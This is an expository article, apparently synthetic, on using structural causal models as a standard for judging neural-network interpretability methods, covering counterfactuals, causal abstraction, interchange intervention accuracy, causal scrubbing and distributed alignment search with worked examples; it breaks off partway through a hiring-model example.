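# Structural causal models as ground truth for judging interpretability methods

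## What a structural causal model says and why it can serve as a standard

A structural causal model (SCM) is a mathematical description of a system that specifies how each variable's value is produced from the values of other variables. Geneticists and economists worked with early versions in the first half of the twentieth century, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the models their present general form in the 1990s. Epidemiologists, statisticians and social scientists use them to work out what a treatment or policy would change. More recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks have begun using them for a different purpose.

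A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The layers compute intermediate numbers, called activations, using weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on examples. Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Explanations are easy to propose, so the field needs a way to tell a correct one from one that only sounds right. Many researchers use a structural causal model (SCM) as that standard. They count an explanation as correct if changing something inside the network has the effect the SCM predicts. What this test can establish depends on what an SCM contains, especially what it contains beyond a table of probabilities.

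### Variables, equations and noise

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define an SCM by four components. The endogenous variables V are those whose values the model accounts for. The exogenous variables U stand for everything outside the model that bears on it. A set F contains one function for each endogenous variable, and a probability distribution P(U) gives the chance of each combination of outside circumstances. The function for a variable V_i takes the values of some other endogenous variables, its parents, together with some of the exogenous ones, and returns a value:

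V_i = f_i(parents of V_i, U_i)

This is the variable's structural equation. The exogenous variables are usually called noise, but they can be real influences that the model's author has chosen to leave unexplained, such as a patient's genes and income in a medical study.

A structural equation has to be read in one direction, like an assignment in a computer program. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease X and a symptom Y, with Y = βX + U_Y, where the value of Y is computed from X and U_Y. Algebra allows the rearrangement X = (Y − U_Y)/β, which could be misread as the symptom causing the disease. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright recorded the direction by drawing a diagram beside the equations, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The causal graph of an SCM likewise has an arrow into each variable from each of its parents.

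Most of a structural causal model's assumptions are expressed by its missing arrows. An arrow from X to Y leaves open how strong the influence is. If there is no arrow, changing X does not change Y as long as Y's actual parents and its noise stay fixed. If the arrows form no loops, every variable can be computed from the noise, starting with the variables that have no parents and continuing with those that depend on them. Pearl also requires autonomy, which means that each equation represents a separate mechanism and changing one leaves the others in force.

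### Interventions

Because the equations are autonomous, the model can represent an action as an intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. We write do(X = x) for the intervention that sets X to x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y in the altered model. This distribution can differ from P(Y | X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x.

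Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction between observing and intervening with two hidden dice, of which an observer sees only the sum X and the difference Y. The difference is zero in one roll out of six. If the observer learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show a one, so the difference is certainly zero. Under the intervention do(X = 2), somebody reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The chance of a zero difference then stays at one in six, because the sum has no effect on the difference.

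In their medical example, the two quantities support opposite conclusions about a drug. Doctors in an invented population give the drug to 90 per cent of patients with high blood pressure and 10 per cent of the others. Only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure, and the drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else who takes it. Giving it to the whole population would result in 25 per cent survival, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it, even though the observed survival rate is 74 per cent among patients who took the drug and 32 per cent among those who did not.

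### Counterfactuals in three steps

An interventional probability describes what happens across a population when somebody intervenes. A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one past case under an intervention that nobody made. Its definition holds the noise fixed. Pearl writes Y_x(u) for the value Y takes when the noise is u and the constant x replaces the equation for X.

Computing it takes three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction. First infer the noise from the observations. Then replace the equation of the variable in question by a constant. Finally, recompute everything else from the altered equations and the inferred noise. Work as recent as *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) still evaluates counterfactuals this way. A model with three variables is enough to show the procedure:

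X = U_X,  M = 2X + U_M,  Y = X + M + U_Y

Here X affects Y both directly and through M. Suppose that in some case X = 1, M = 3 and Y = 5. The first equation gives U_X = 1, the second gives U_M = 3 − 2 = 1, and the third gives U_Y = 5 − 1 − 3 = 1. To find what Y would have been if X had been 0, we replace the first equation with X = 0 and keep the other two. Then M = 0 + 1 = 1, and Y = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

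Changing X only in the last equation and leaving M at its observed value of 3 gives the wrong answer, Y = 0 + 3 + 1 = 4.

| Variable | Observed case | X set to 0 | X set to 0, M wrongly held at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The 4 is the correct value of Y under a different intervention, do(X = 0, M = 3), which cuts off the route through M. Setting only X to 0 lowers Y from 5 to 2, with one unit of the drop coming from the direct route and two through M. The direction of causation also matters. Y appears in neither X's equation nor M's, so setting Y to some value would leave X at 1 and M at 3.

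The counterfactual also differs from the interventional average. If each noise term averages zero over the population, then Y averages zero under do(X = 0). The counterfactual value of Y for this case is 2 because its noise was above average, and the counterfactual keeps that noise fixed when X changes.

### Why the equations matter as well as the probabilities

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues describe them as seeing, doing and imagining. In the drug example, one counterfactual question is whether the patients who died without the drug would have lived with it. The equations imply that only about 2 per cent would have. No trial could measure that percentage directly, because no one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

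A fully specified SCM determines the answers to questions on every rung, but data from one rung are rarely enough to answer questions on the next. For example, associations alone don't determine the effects of interventions when n variables are always either all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) generates such data from a tree in which a fair coin sets the root variable and every other variable copies its parent. There are n^(n−1) possible trees, or nine for three variables, and they all produce the same observations. Interventions can distinguish them, because forcing one variable to 0 also forces its descendants to 0 but leaves the other variables as random as before.

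At the next step, interventions are not enough either. Let X and U be independent fair coins, with U unobserved, and compare the equations Y = U and Y = X xor U for a third variable Y, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| X | U | Y if Y = U | Y if Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under either equation, the four combinations of X and Y are equally frequent. Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is fixed at either value, and the same is true of X when Y is fixed, so no experiment that sets X or Y can distinguish the two models. In any single case, however, flipping X would leave Y unchanged under the first equation and change it under the second. For example, if X = 0 and Y = 0, both equations require U = 0. If X had been 1, Y would have been 0 under the first equation and 1 under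 the second.

The same ambiguity affects real trials. If half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing. It may also cure half the patients and harm the other half, who would have recovered without it, or do some mixture of the two. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes a family of SCMs for a binary cause and effect that agree on all observations and interventions but differ in the probability that flipping the cause would have flipped the effect. In the drug example, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1. With a known causal graph and no hidden common causes, observational data can determine the effects of interventions, but knowing the graph does not settle the counterfactuals.

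Bareinboim and colleagues prove that almost all SCMs have such gaps. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that if a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, its rungs are distinct with probability one. Emadi measures the size of the gap. With m independent copies of the coin pair, each of which may follow either equation, 2^m models agree on every intervention, so specifying all the counterfactuals takes about m more bits.

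Some statisticians have concluded that counterfactuals have no place in science. The objection, which *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) takes from the statistician Philip Dawid, is that nobody can observe the same noise under two different interventions, so claims about both outcomes together are untestable in principle. Pearl replies that such a claim has a definite meaning because it picks out the noise values for which one altered model gives the first outcome and another altered model gives the second. This answers the charge of meaninglessness but does not provide a way to test the claim, and no such test exists for patients.

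### A neural network is already a structural causal model

For neural networks a test does exist, because a network is itself an SCM and nothing in it is hidden. Its variables are the inputs, the activations and the output, and its weights and arithmetic supply the equations. The inputs do the work that exogenous variables do elsewhere, and once they are in place everything after them is deterministic. (Chatbots vary their wording because a separate step draws words at random from the probabilities that the network has computed.) A network small enough to write out in full has inputs a and b, two hidden units and an output y:

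h1 = max(0, a − b),  h2 = max(0, b − a),  y = h1 + h2

On the input a = 5, b = 2, the hidden units take the values 3 and 0, and the output is 3. To find what the output would have been if h1 had been 0, we run the network again on the same input, overwrite h1 with 0, and get y = 0. Abduction is trivial because the input is known and there is no other noise to infer.

Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that experiments on people cannot reach the top rung because we cannot rerun an experiment on subjects who took a drug and see how they fare without it. With a network, we can do this as often as we like. In the coin example, this would mean holding U fixed while flipping X, which distinguishes the two equations. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem does not rule this out, because it has exceptions in which interventions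 determine the counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues give as one exception a model in which Y copies X with no noise of its own, and a network's activations likewise follow from their parents without noise.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network, in the form of vectors and weights, but that these facts give people no grasp of the principles behind its behaviour. A reader can see that the network above computes the distance between a and b only because the network is so small. Large language models have billions of weights. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab call this something of a paradox, since one can trace every arithmetic operation in a network and still be unable to tell whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

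An explanation therefore has to be a second, simpler SCM with a few variables that mean something to people. Interpretability researchers call this SCM the high-level model and the network the low-level model. A high-level model can be clear, plausible, and match the network's outputs, yet have nothing to do with how the network works. The Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. Another is that it adds the last two and then the first. Both algorithms give the same total for every input. On the input 1, 3, 5, both give 9, but the intermediate sum is 4 in the first and 8 in the second.

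The two algorithms give different outputs under intervention. Setting the intermediate sum to 9 makes the first give 9 + 5 = 14 and the second 1 + 9 = 10. Each algorithm yields a prediction about the network once researchers also hypothesize which part of the network holds the intermediate sum. They can then overwrite that part with the value it takes when the sum is 9 and check the output. If the network's output matches an algorithm's for all such interventions, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

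The standard has to be an SCM because only a model with equations for its internal variables implies anything about what happens when those variables change. Both addition algorithms would match a table of inputs and outputs perfectly, so the table could not distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues also point out that researchers can measure and set every activation in a network exactly, so they can hold claims about its structure to a stricter experimental standard than is usually possible in the study of weather, brains or economies.

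### What a target causal model may describe

The target causal model is the SCM that researchers choose as the standard for judging a network or an interpretability method. It can describe how the inputs were generated, a mechanism that researchers built into a network, or a mechanism that they hypothesize a network learned in ordinary training. These models look much alike on paper, but "ground truth" means something different in each case.

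A model of how customer reviews come about might have variables for the quality of the food and the service, each of which affects what the customer writes. Ground truth here means the process in the world that produced the texts, whether or not anything inside the network resembles it. Bareinboim and colleagues use the phrase in nearly this sense, for an underlying reality that investigators can seldom see in full. The reviewer's mood and habits are part of the noise and, as with patients, nobody can have the same person write the review again on the same evening after a better meal. Researchers can repeat the network's response to a given text exactly, but they must estimate the text that the customer would have written, or generate it from a process they designed.

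When researchers build the mechanism themselves, the ground truth is the design they put into the network, and they know it to the extent that the construction worked. The Stanford AI Lab describes one way to do this, called interchange intervention training. In the addition example, the network learns both to give correct sums and to give the output that the target causal model predicts when a chosen hidden unit holds the value for 4 + 5 from another input. This produces a network with a known internal variable in a known place, so if an interpretability method fails to find that variable, researchers can tell that the method has made a mistake.

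A network trained in the ordinary way has no known design to check against. Researchers who suspect that it adds the first two numbers first have only a conjecture, and the only ground truth is how the network responds to interventions, which the proposed causal model may or may not predict. A mismatch is then evidence against the proposed model or against the claim about where its variables are located in the network, whereas in a purpose-built network it would point to a faulty construction or a faulty method. A match is harder to interpret, because other models may pass the same tests. The two coin equations, for example, matched on every experiment with X and Y but described different mechanisms.

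## A small network tested against an algorithm for comparing pairs

In the hierarchical equality task, the input is two pairs of objects. The answer is True if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and False if they match within only one. So (triangle, triangle, square, square) and (triangle, square, square, pentagon) are both True, and (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) is False. Psychologists have long used the task to test relational reasoning, because its last step compares relations rather than objects. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network on the task and asked whether it reached its answers by the steps a person would probably take. Answering this requires an exact account of what it means for a network to follow an algorithm, and the task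 is small enough to give that account in full.

### Two causal models that give the same answers

The obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. Written as an SCM with inputs x1 to x4, it has two inner variables and an output:

Y1 = [x1 = x2],  Y2 = [x3 = x4],  Z = [Y1 = Y2]

Square brackets around a statement denote its truth value, True or False. The causal graph is a tree in which x1 and x2 feed Y1, x3 and x4 feed Y2, and Y1 and Y2 feed Z.

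Another SCM for the same task has a single inner variable, which merely copies the first object:

W = x1,  Z = [(W = x2) = (x3 = x4)]

This copy model does all its comparisons in the last step. Like the tree model, it gives the right answer for every input, but an interchange intervention can distinguish the two. Such an intervention runs a model on one input, the base, while setting a chosen inner variable to the value it has with another input, the source. For example, the base could be (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source could be (square, square, triangle, triangle).

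| | Tree model, swapping Y1 | Copy model, swapping W |
|---|---|---|
| Inner variable on the base | True | triangle |
| Inner variable on the source | True | square |
| First pair counts as equal after the swap | True | False |
| Second pair counts as equal | False | False |
| Output after the swap | False | True |

The swap changes nothing in the tree model, since the first pair matches in both inputs. In the copy model, it replaces a triangle from the base input with a square. The square does not match x2, so both pairs now count as unequal and the output becomes True. If researchers make the corresponding swap inside a network and its answer stays False, that answer is correct under the tree model but wrong under the copy model. The network's behaviour can therefore be judged only against a chosen target causal model.

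The two models make the same prediction for many swaps. With (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source, for instance, both predict True. Their predictions differ only when the source's first object matches either the source's second object or the base's second object, but not both. If every object is equally likely to be a triangle, a square or a pentagon, each match has probability 1/3 and the two are independent, so the models disagree on 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of all swaps. A network that followed the copy model perfectly would therefore give the tree model's answer about 56 per cent of the time.

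### A network that follows the tree model

To see the tree model inside a network, it helps to start with one whose design is known. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set the weights of such a network by hand. A simplified version needs only one number for each object, say 1 for a triangle, 2 for a square and 3 for a pentagon:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2),  h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4),  h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

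s = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)| − 0.9 × (h1 + h2 + h3 + h4)

The network outputs False if s is positive and True otherwise. (A few more hidden units can compute the absolute value.) The sum h1 + h2 is the distance between the first two codes, and h3 + h4 is the distance between the other two. If both distances are zero, s is zero. If only one is zero, s is a tenth of the other distance, which is positive. If neither is zero, the subtracted term is larger than the first, so s is negative. The network's output is therefore correct in all three cases.

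On the base input, the four hidden units are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and s is 0.1, so the answer is False. The source (square, square, triangle, triangle) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, so copying them into the base run changes nothing and the answer stays False, as the tree model predicts. The source (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) gives h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Copying these values into the base run makes both distances 1, which lowers s to −1.8 and changes the answer to True. The tree model also predicts this, because Y1 becomes False and therefore equals Y2.

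### When one model is an abstraction of another

Two successful swaps prove little. The general condition says that intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. Let M be the low-level model and M* the high-level one. Write Solve(M_I) for the values that all of M's variables take under an intervention I. A function τ translates low-level values into high-level values, and a function ω translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. The condition is

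τ(Solve(M_I)) = Solve(M*_ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω translates. In the last example, I runs the network on the base with h1 set to 1 and h2 to 0. Solving the network and translating the result gives Y1 = False, Y2 = False and Z = True. Going the other way, ω(I) runs the tree model on the base with Y1 set to False, and solving that also gives Y2 = False and Z = True.

The function ω must map at least one low-level intervention to each high-level intervention under study. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, its translation must also extend the other's translation. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this relation between SCMs as an "exact transformation". *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes it as perhaps the first notion of causal abstraction in the literature, and the weakest. An exact transformation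 lets τ combine low-level variables in any way, so a high-level variable need not correspond to its own separate set of low-level variables.

Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern closed that gap in 2019 with constructive abstraction, an idea implicit in work by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon from 1994. It requires an alignment, which has two parts. The first is a partition, which assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlaps, and puts the unused ones in a leftover set. The second is a family of value maps, one for each high-level variable, which say what the settings of its low-level variables mean. For the hand-built network the alignment is:

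| High-level variable | Part of the network | True when |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 | h1 and h2 | both are 0 |
| Y2 | h3 and h4 | both are 0 |
| Z | s | s is not positive |

Each input maps to itself, and the units that compute the absolute value go in the leftover set. An alignment determines τ and ω. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model if the consistency equation holds for that τ and ω.

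The definition also applies to systems other than neural networks. Lorenz and Tull retell an example in which 99 people vote on a petition. The low-level model has a variable for every vote. The high-level model has a variable for the number of supporters in each of three groups of 33 voters, and one for the verdict, which is yes if the total exceeds 49. Setting one group's count to 20 corresponds to more than 500 million low-level interventions, one for each way of choosing 20 supporters out of 33. Under the definition, all of them must lead to the verdict that the high-level model predicts.

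Geiger and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* that any alignment breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation removes the leftover variables, here the units for the absolute value, and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines h1 and h2 into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, and does the same for h3 and h4. Value merge treats different values as one. The pair (h1, h2) can be (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 2), and the tree model keeps only the difference between (0, 0) and the rest.

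Value merge determines how finely an explanation describes its causes. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, naming crimson as the cause is misleading, since the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging too much is a worse mistake. Suppose someone merged distances of 0 and 1 in the hand-built network. When the second pair differs by 1, the network answers False if the first distance is 0 and True if it is 1. The merged variable would have the same value in both cases, so no equation for Z could be right in both.

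No input makes h1 and h2 positive at the same time, so the inputs don't determine which values in the tree model the value maps should assign to that combination. Beckers and Halpern require a value map to cover every setting. Geiger and colleagues allow gaps, and in practice they fill in the maps from the inputs. They map the activations that an input produces in the units aligned with Y1 to the value of Y1 on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of Y1, no such map exists and the abstraction fails. Lorenz and Tull call the resulting relation interchange abstraction. It is weaker than full constructive abstraction because it covers only settings that real inputs can bring about.

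With this restriction, a small enough network can be checked exhaustively. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with separate sources for Y1 and Y2. Geiger and colleagues used code to check their hand-built network and confirmed that the consistency equation holds in every case.

### From a yes-or-no condition to a score

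Networks trained on harder tasks almost never satisfy the equation everywhere. Approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The researcher must choose how to measure the similarity between the translated low-level result and the high-level one, how often to sample each intervention, and how to summarise the similarities. The summary can be an average, which gives the typical agreement, or the largest discrepancy, which gives the worst case and which Beckers and colleagues used in another 2019 paper.

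Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) makes the simplest choices. It samples interchange interventions, looks only at the outputs, counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, and takes the average:

IIA = E_I [ 1( Out(τ(Solve(M_I))) = Out(Solve(M*_ω(I))) ) ]

Here E_I is the average over sampled interventions, Out selects the output variable, and 1( ) equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. If the base and the source are always the same input, each swap leaves the values unchanged, so IIA equals ordinary task accuracy.

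A score should be compared with a baseline of roughly 50 per cent, rather than one near zero. Suppose researchers choose a part of the network that has no influence on the output. Swapping it never changes the answer, which matches the tree model's prediction whenever Y1 has the same value on base and source. With three equally likely shapes, that happens in (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 of cases, so an inert set of units in a network that solves the task would score 56 per cent. If researchers balance the swaps so that half of them should give each answer, guessing would score 50 per cent.

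A perfect IIA score does not establish the full abstraction relation. Erik, a researcher who compared several such tests in a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that IIA checks only outputs, while the consistency equation also covers inner variables. A high-level model can therefore include invented mechanisms that never affect its output and still score perfectly. If a network's output is constant, any high-level model with the same constant output gets a perfect score, whatever happens inside it. Geiger and colleagues did prove that a perfect score implies abstraction when the high-level model has one inner variable.

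Swapping one variable at a time can also fail to expose a wrong explanation. Erik's example is a network that computes the same result in several copies and takes a majority vote. Changing one copy never changes the outcome of the vote, so a hypothesis that assigns each copy a different role can pass every test that swaps only one copy. It fails once researchers swap several copies together, which is why later versions of the method take values from two or more sources at once.

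### Testing what should not matter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed causal scrubbing, which uses the high-level model differently. Researchers replace activations throughout the network with activations from other inputs, but only in ways that the hypothesis implies should make no difference. If a part of the network is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its new activation can come from any input. If a part carries a high-level variable, its new activation must come from an input on which that variable has the same value as on the base input. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as it did before the replacements.

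Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions allow different swaps in the hand-built network. Under the tree model, scrubbing may fill h1 and h2 from (square, square, triangle, triangle), because Y1 is True for both that input and the base, and the answer should remain False. It would never use (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), where Y1 is False. An interchange intervention does use that input, and then checks that the answer changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing uses the high-level model only to select swaps and never intervenes on it. Geiger and colleagues conclude in *Causal Abstraction* that scrubbing amounts to testing a model with three variables: the input, the output and whether scrubbing took place.

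Each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Erik gives the example of a hypothesis that every part of the network simply stores everything it receives. Under this hypothesis all information matters, so there is nothing for scrubbing to replace, and the hypothesis passes without being tested. Scrubbing also compares average results before and after replacement, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

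In another respect, scrubbing is stricter. It first unfolds the network into a tree, with a separate copy of each unit for every path from input to output. A unit that feeds two later units can then pass each one a value from a different input, which creates mixtures that ordinary swaps cannot produce. A drawback is that the number of copies can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

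### A first study on a language model

Unlike the hand-built network, a trained network does not come with an alignment to a causal model. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues described how to look for one by stating a causal model, searching the network for places that might carry its variables, and testing each candidate with interchange interventions. They applied this to BERT, a language model from Google, on the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were generated from templates (for example, "every baker eats no bread"), and an algorithm labelled each pair by working out the relations between matching words and phrases and combining them up a tree. BERT got 88.5 per cent of the test pairs right, while a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, got 46 per cent.

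The researchers asked whether BERT computed the same intermediate relations as the algorithm, such as the relation between the noun phrases at the end of the two sentences ("odd idea" and "idea", for example). They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran all million ordered pairs as base and source. They linked two examples if the swap gave the predicted label in both directions, then looked for the largest group in which all examples were linked to each other. The abstraction holds for every pair in such a group. They also required at least one swap in the group to change the predicted label, so that a location with no effect could not qualify.

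For the noun-phrase relation, the largest group in BERT had 383 of the 1,000 examples, at a location in the fourth layer, while the LSTM's largest group had 7. BERT's largest groups for the other relations in the tree had between 55 and 214. This is good evidence that BERT had picked up part of the algorithm's structure and the LSTM had not. The evidence about which part is weaker, because the team also tried similar causal models whose inner variable took in two, three or five words instead of the four in the noun phrases, and the best of these reached 372. The difference of 11 examples is small, given that each figure is the best of many locations.

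The study also compared interventions with probes, the more common tool at the time. A probe is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations. Probes found the noun-phrase relation in nearly every location, but interventions found only a few locations where it affected the answer. An artificial network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. For inputs i, j and k, the units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output depends only on the second. A probe will recover i + j from the first unit without error, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

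### Distributed alignment search

Searching by trial has two drawbacks. The number of possible alignments is enormous, since a layer of 32 neurons contains about 600 million sets of 16. The search also assumes that each high-level variable is represented by its own separate set of neurons, although connectionist researchers in the 1980s had already argued that one neuron can help represent several things.

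Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a network that computes "and". Its two inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and its hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2,  h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers true if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A natural hypothesis is that h1 carries the first input and h2 the second. If so, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), replacing the base's h1 with the source's should make the network compute "true and true" and answer true. But the source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network answers false. The swap fails because the hidden values are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so h1 and h2 each mix both inputs. Rotating the hidden values back recovers the inputs exactly. Swapping the first recovered input and then rotating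 forward again gives an h1 of 0.60 and an h2 of 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network answers true.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a rotation automatically. It repeats the following steps over many pairs of base and source:

1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the activations of the chosen layer in each run.
2. Multiply both sets of activations by a matrix R, which rotates them into new coordinates.
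3. Replace some of the base's coordinates, those set aside for the high-level variable, with the source's.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to the original coordinates, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the label that the target causal model gives for the same swap, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.

In a formula, with "keep" selecting the coordinates that stay and "take" those that change,

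h_new = R⁻¹( keep(R h_base) + take(R h_source) )

The method changes only R, leaving the network's weights and the target causal model fixed. It keeps R orthogonal, so R can rotate the activations but not stretch them. *Causal Abstraction* treats the rotated network as a translated copy of the original and applies the same definition of constructive abstraction to it, with rotated coordinates in place of neurons. More generally, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a search for an invertible alignment map that splits a layer into one subspace for each high-level variable, plus an extra one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

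The researcher still picks the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates along with the rotation. In both versions, the researcher has to supply the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the approach as "what-then-where" because the researcher first decides what the network might compute and then searches for where it does so.

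### What the search found in a trained network

For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a random vector, so no object resembled another except by being identical to it. After 1.92 million training examples the networks answered perfectly, even for vectors they had never met. The researchers then built about 640,000 swaps for each of three candidate SCMs and trained a rotation for each. The candidates were the tree model, a version of it with Y1 as the only inner variable, and the copy model. The highest IIA for each was:

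| | Tree model | Y1 only | Copy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS, first layer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| DAS, second layer | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| DAS, third layer | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Sets of adjacent neurons, first layer | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neurons closest to the DAS solution, first layer | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The labels were balanced, so guessing would score 0.50. In the first layer, the tree model fits perfectly, while the copy model does no better than chance even though it solves the task just as well. The DAS search was equally thorough for both, which makes this contrast the most convincing part of the result. The score for the model with Y1 alone adds less evidence, because marginalising Y2 out of the tree model produces exactly that model. The two agree on every swap of Y1, so a network that follows the tree model must also follow the smaller one. By the second layer, the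 fit of both the tree model and the smaller model has largely disappeared, so the tree model describes one stage of the computation rather than the whole network.

The scores, including the perfect one, are IIA on the same swaps that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. In the layer of 16 neurons, one coordinate for each variable gave 0.88, two gave 0.97, and only eight gave 1.00, with Y1 and Y2 together filling the entire layer. The comparison with single neurons also makes the advantage of DAS look larger than it is, because the trial search covered only sets of adjacent neurons, and the order of neurons in such a network is arbitrary. Rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons raised the tree model's score from 0.60 to 0.73, which is still far from 1.00 but shows that the trial search had missed better sets.

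The researchers then examined the coordinates that carried Y1, because a network could appear to represent "the first two objects are equal" when it actually represented the two objects separately and compared them later. To test this, they froze the first rotation and trained another within its subspace to find the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored only 0.50 or 0.51, so as far as a rotation could detect, these coordinates encoded the relation but not the objects themselves.

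The same check gave a different result for BERT. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned it on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", where the right label depends on which word is more general and whether the sentence contains "not". A target causal model with a variable for the relation between the two words reached an IIA of 1.00 in the ninth layer. But the coordinates that carried this relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98, so BERT was storing the two words, which the perfect IIA for their relation had not shown.

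To test how much DAS could achieve with nothing to find, the researchers also applied it to frozen networks with random weights, which answered at chance. When the hidden layer was small, no rotation raised IIA. As they made the layer far larger than the 16-dimensional input, IIA rose, because a big enough random network contains many accidental mechanisms for the search to exploit. They took these results as reassurance that DAS cannot create behaviour out of random structure. The results also show that a high IIA depends partly on the size of the search space, and a search over rotations is fairly restricted. The DAS paper suggests that invertible non-linear maps might suit some variables better, and researchers have since rerun the equality task with such maps. Others have asked whether a learned swap can change the answer more than the network's own activity would.

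## Causal models of how a text was written

Suppose a company uses a language model to sort job applications and wants to know how much an applicant's gender or experience affects the result. Several methods estimate a score for each such concept. To check a score, one would compare the model's prediction for an application with its prediction for the text the same person would have written if the concept had been different. Nobody has that second text, so the target causal model here has to describe how applicants come to write their applications, rather than how a network turns input into output.

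### The effect of a concept on a prediction

Comparing average predictions for texts with and without the concept has the same flaw as comparing survival rates in the drug example. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) discusses this flaw for reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training. If the negative answers in a test set contain more typos, the average scores can differ even for a reward model that ignores sentiment.

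The causal concept effect replaces this comparison with an intervention. Write f(x) for the network's output on a text x, a list with one probability for each class. The average effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

where X is a text drawn from the data-generating process, meaning an SCM together with probability distributions for its noise. The individual effect concerns one text x, written under noise ε:

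ICaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′), noise = ε ] − f(x)

If the concepts and the noise determine every word, the intervention can produce only one text x′, and the individual effect is f(x′) − f(x). The average effect is on the second rung of Pearl's ladder and the individual effect is on the third, so computing the individual effect generally requires the structural equations.

Researchers have also used these effects to judge the reasons that language models give for their own answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) counts such explanations as faithful if the concepts they mention most often are the ones with the largest effects on the answer.

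### Scoring an explanation

A small example shows how to grade a method against known effects. A hiring model sorts applicants into three classes, and we have its predictions for one application and two counterfactual versions of it.

| | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With more education | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| With volunteering | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

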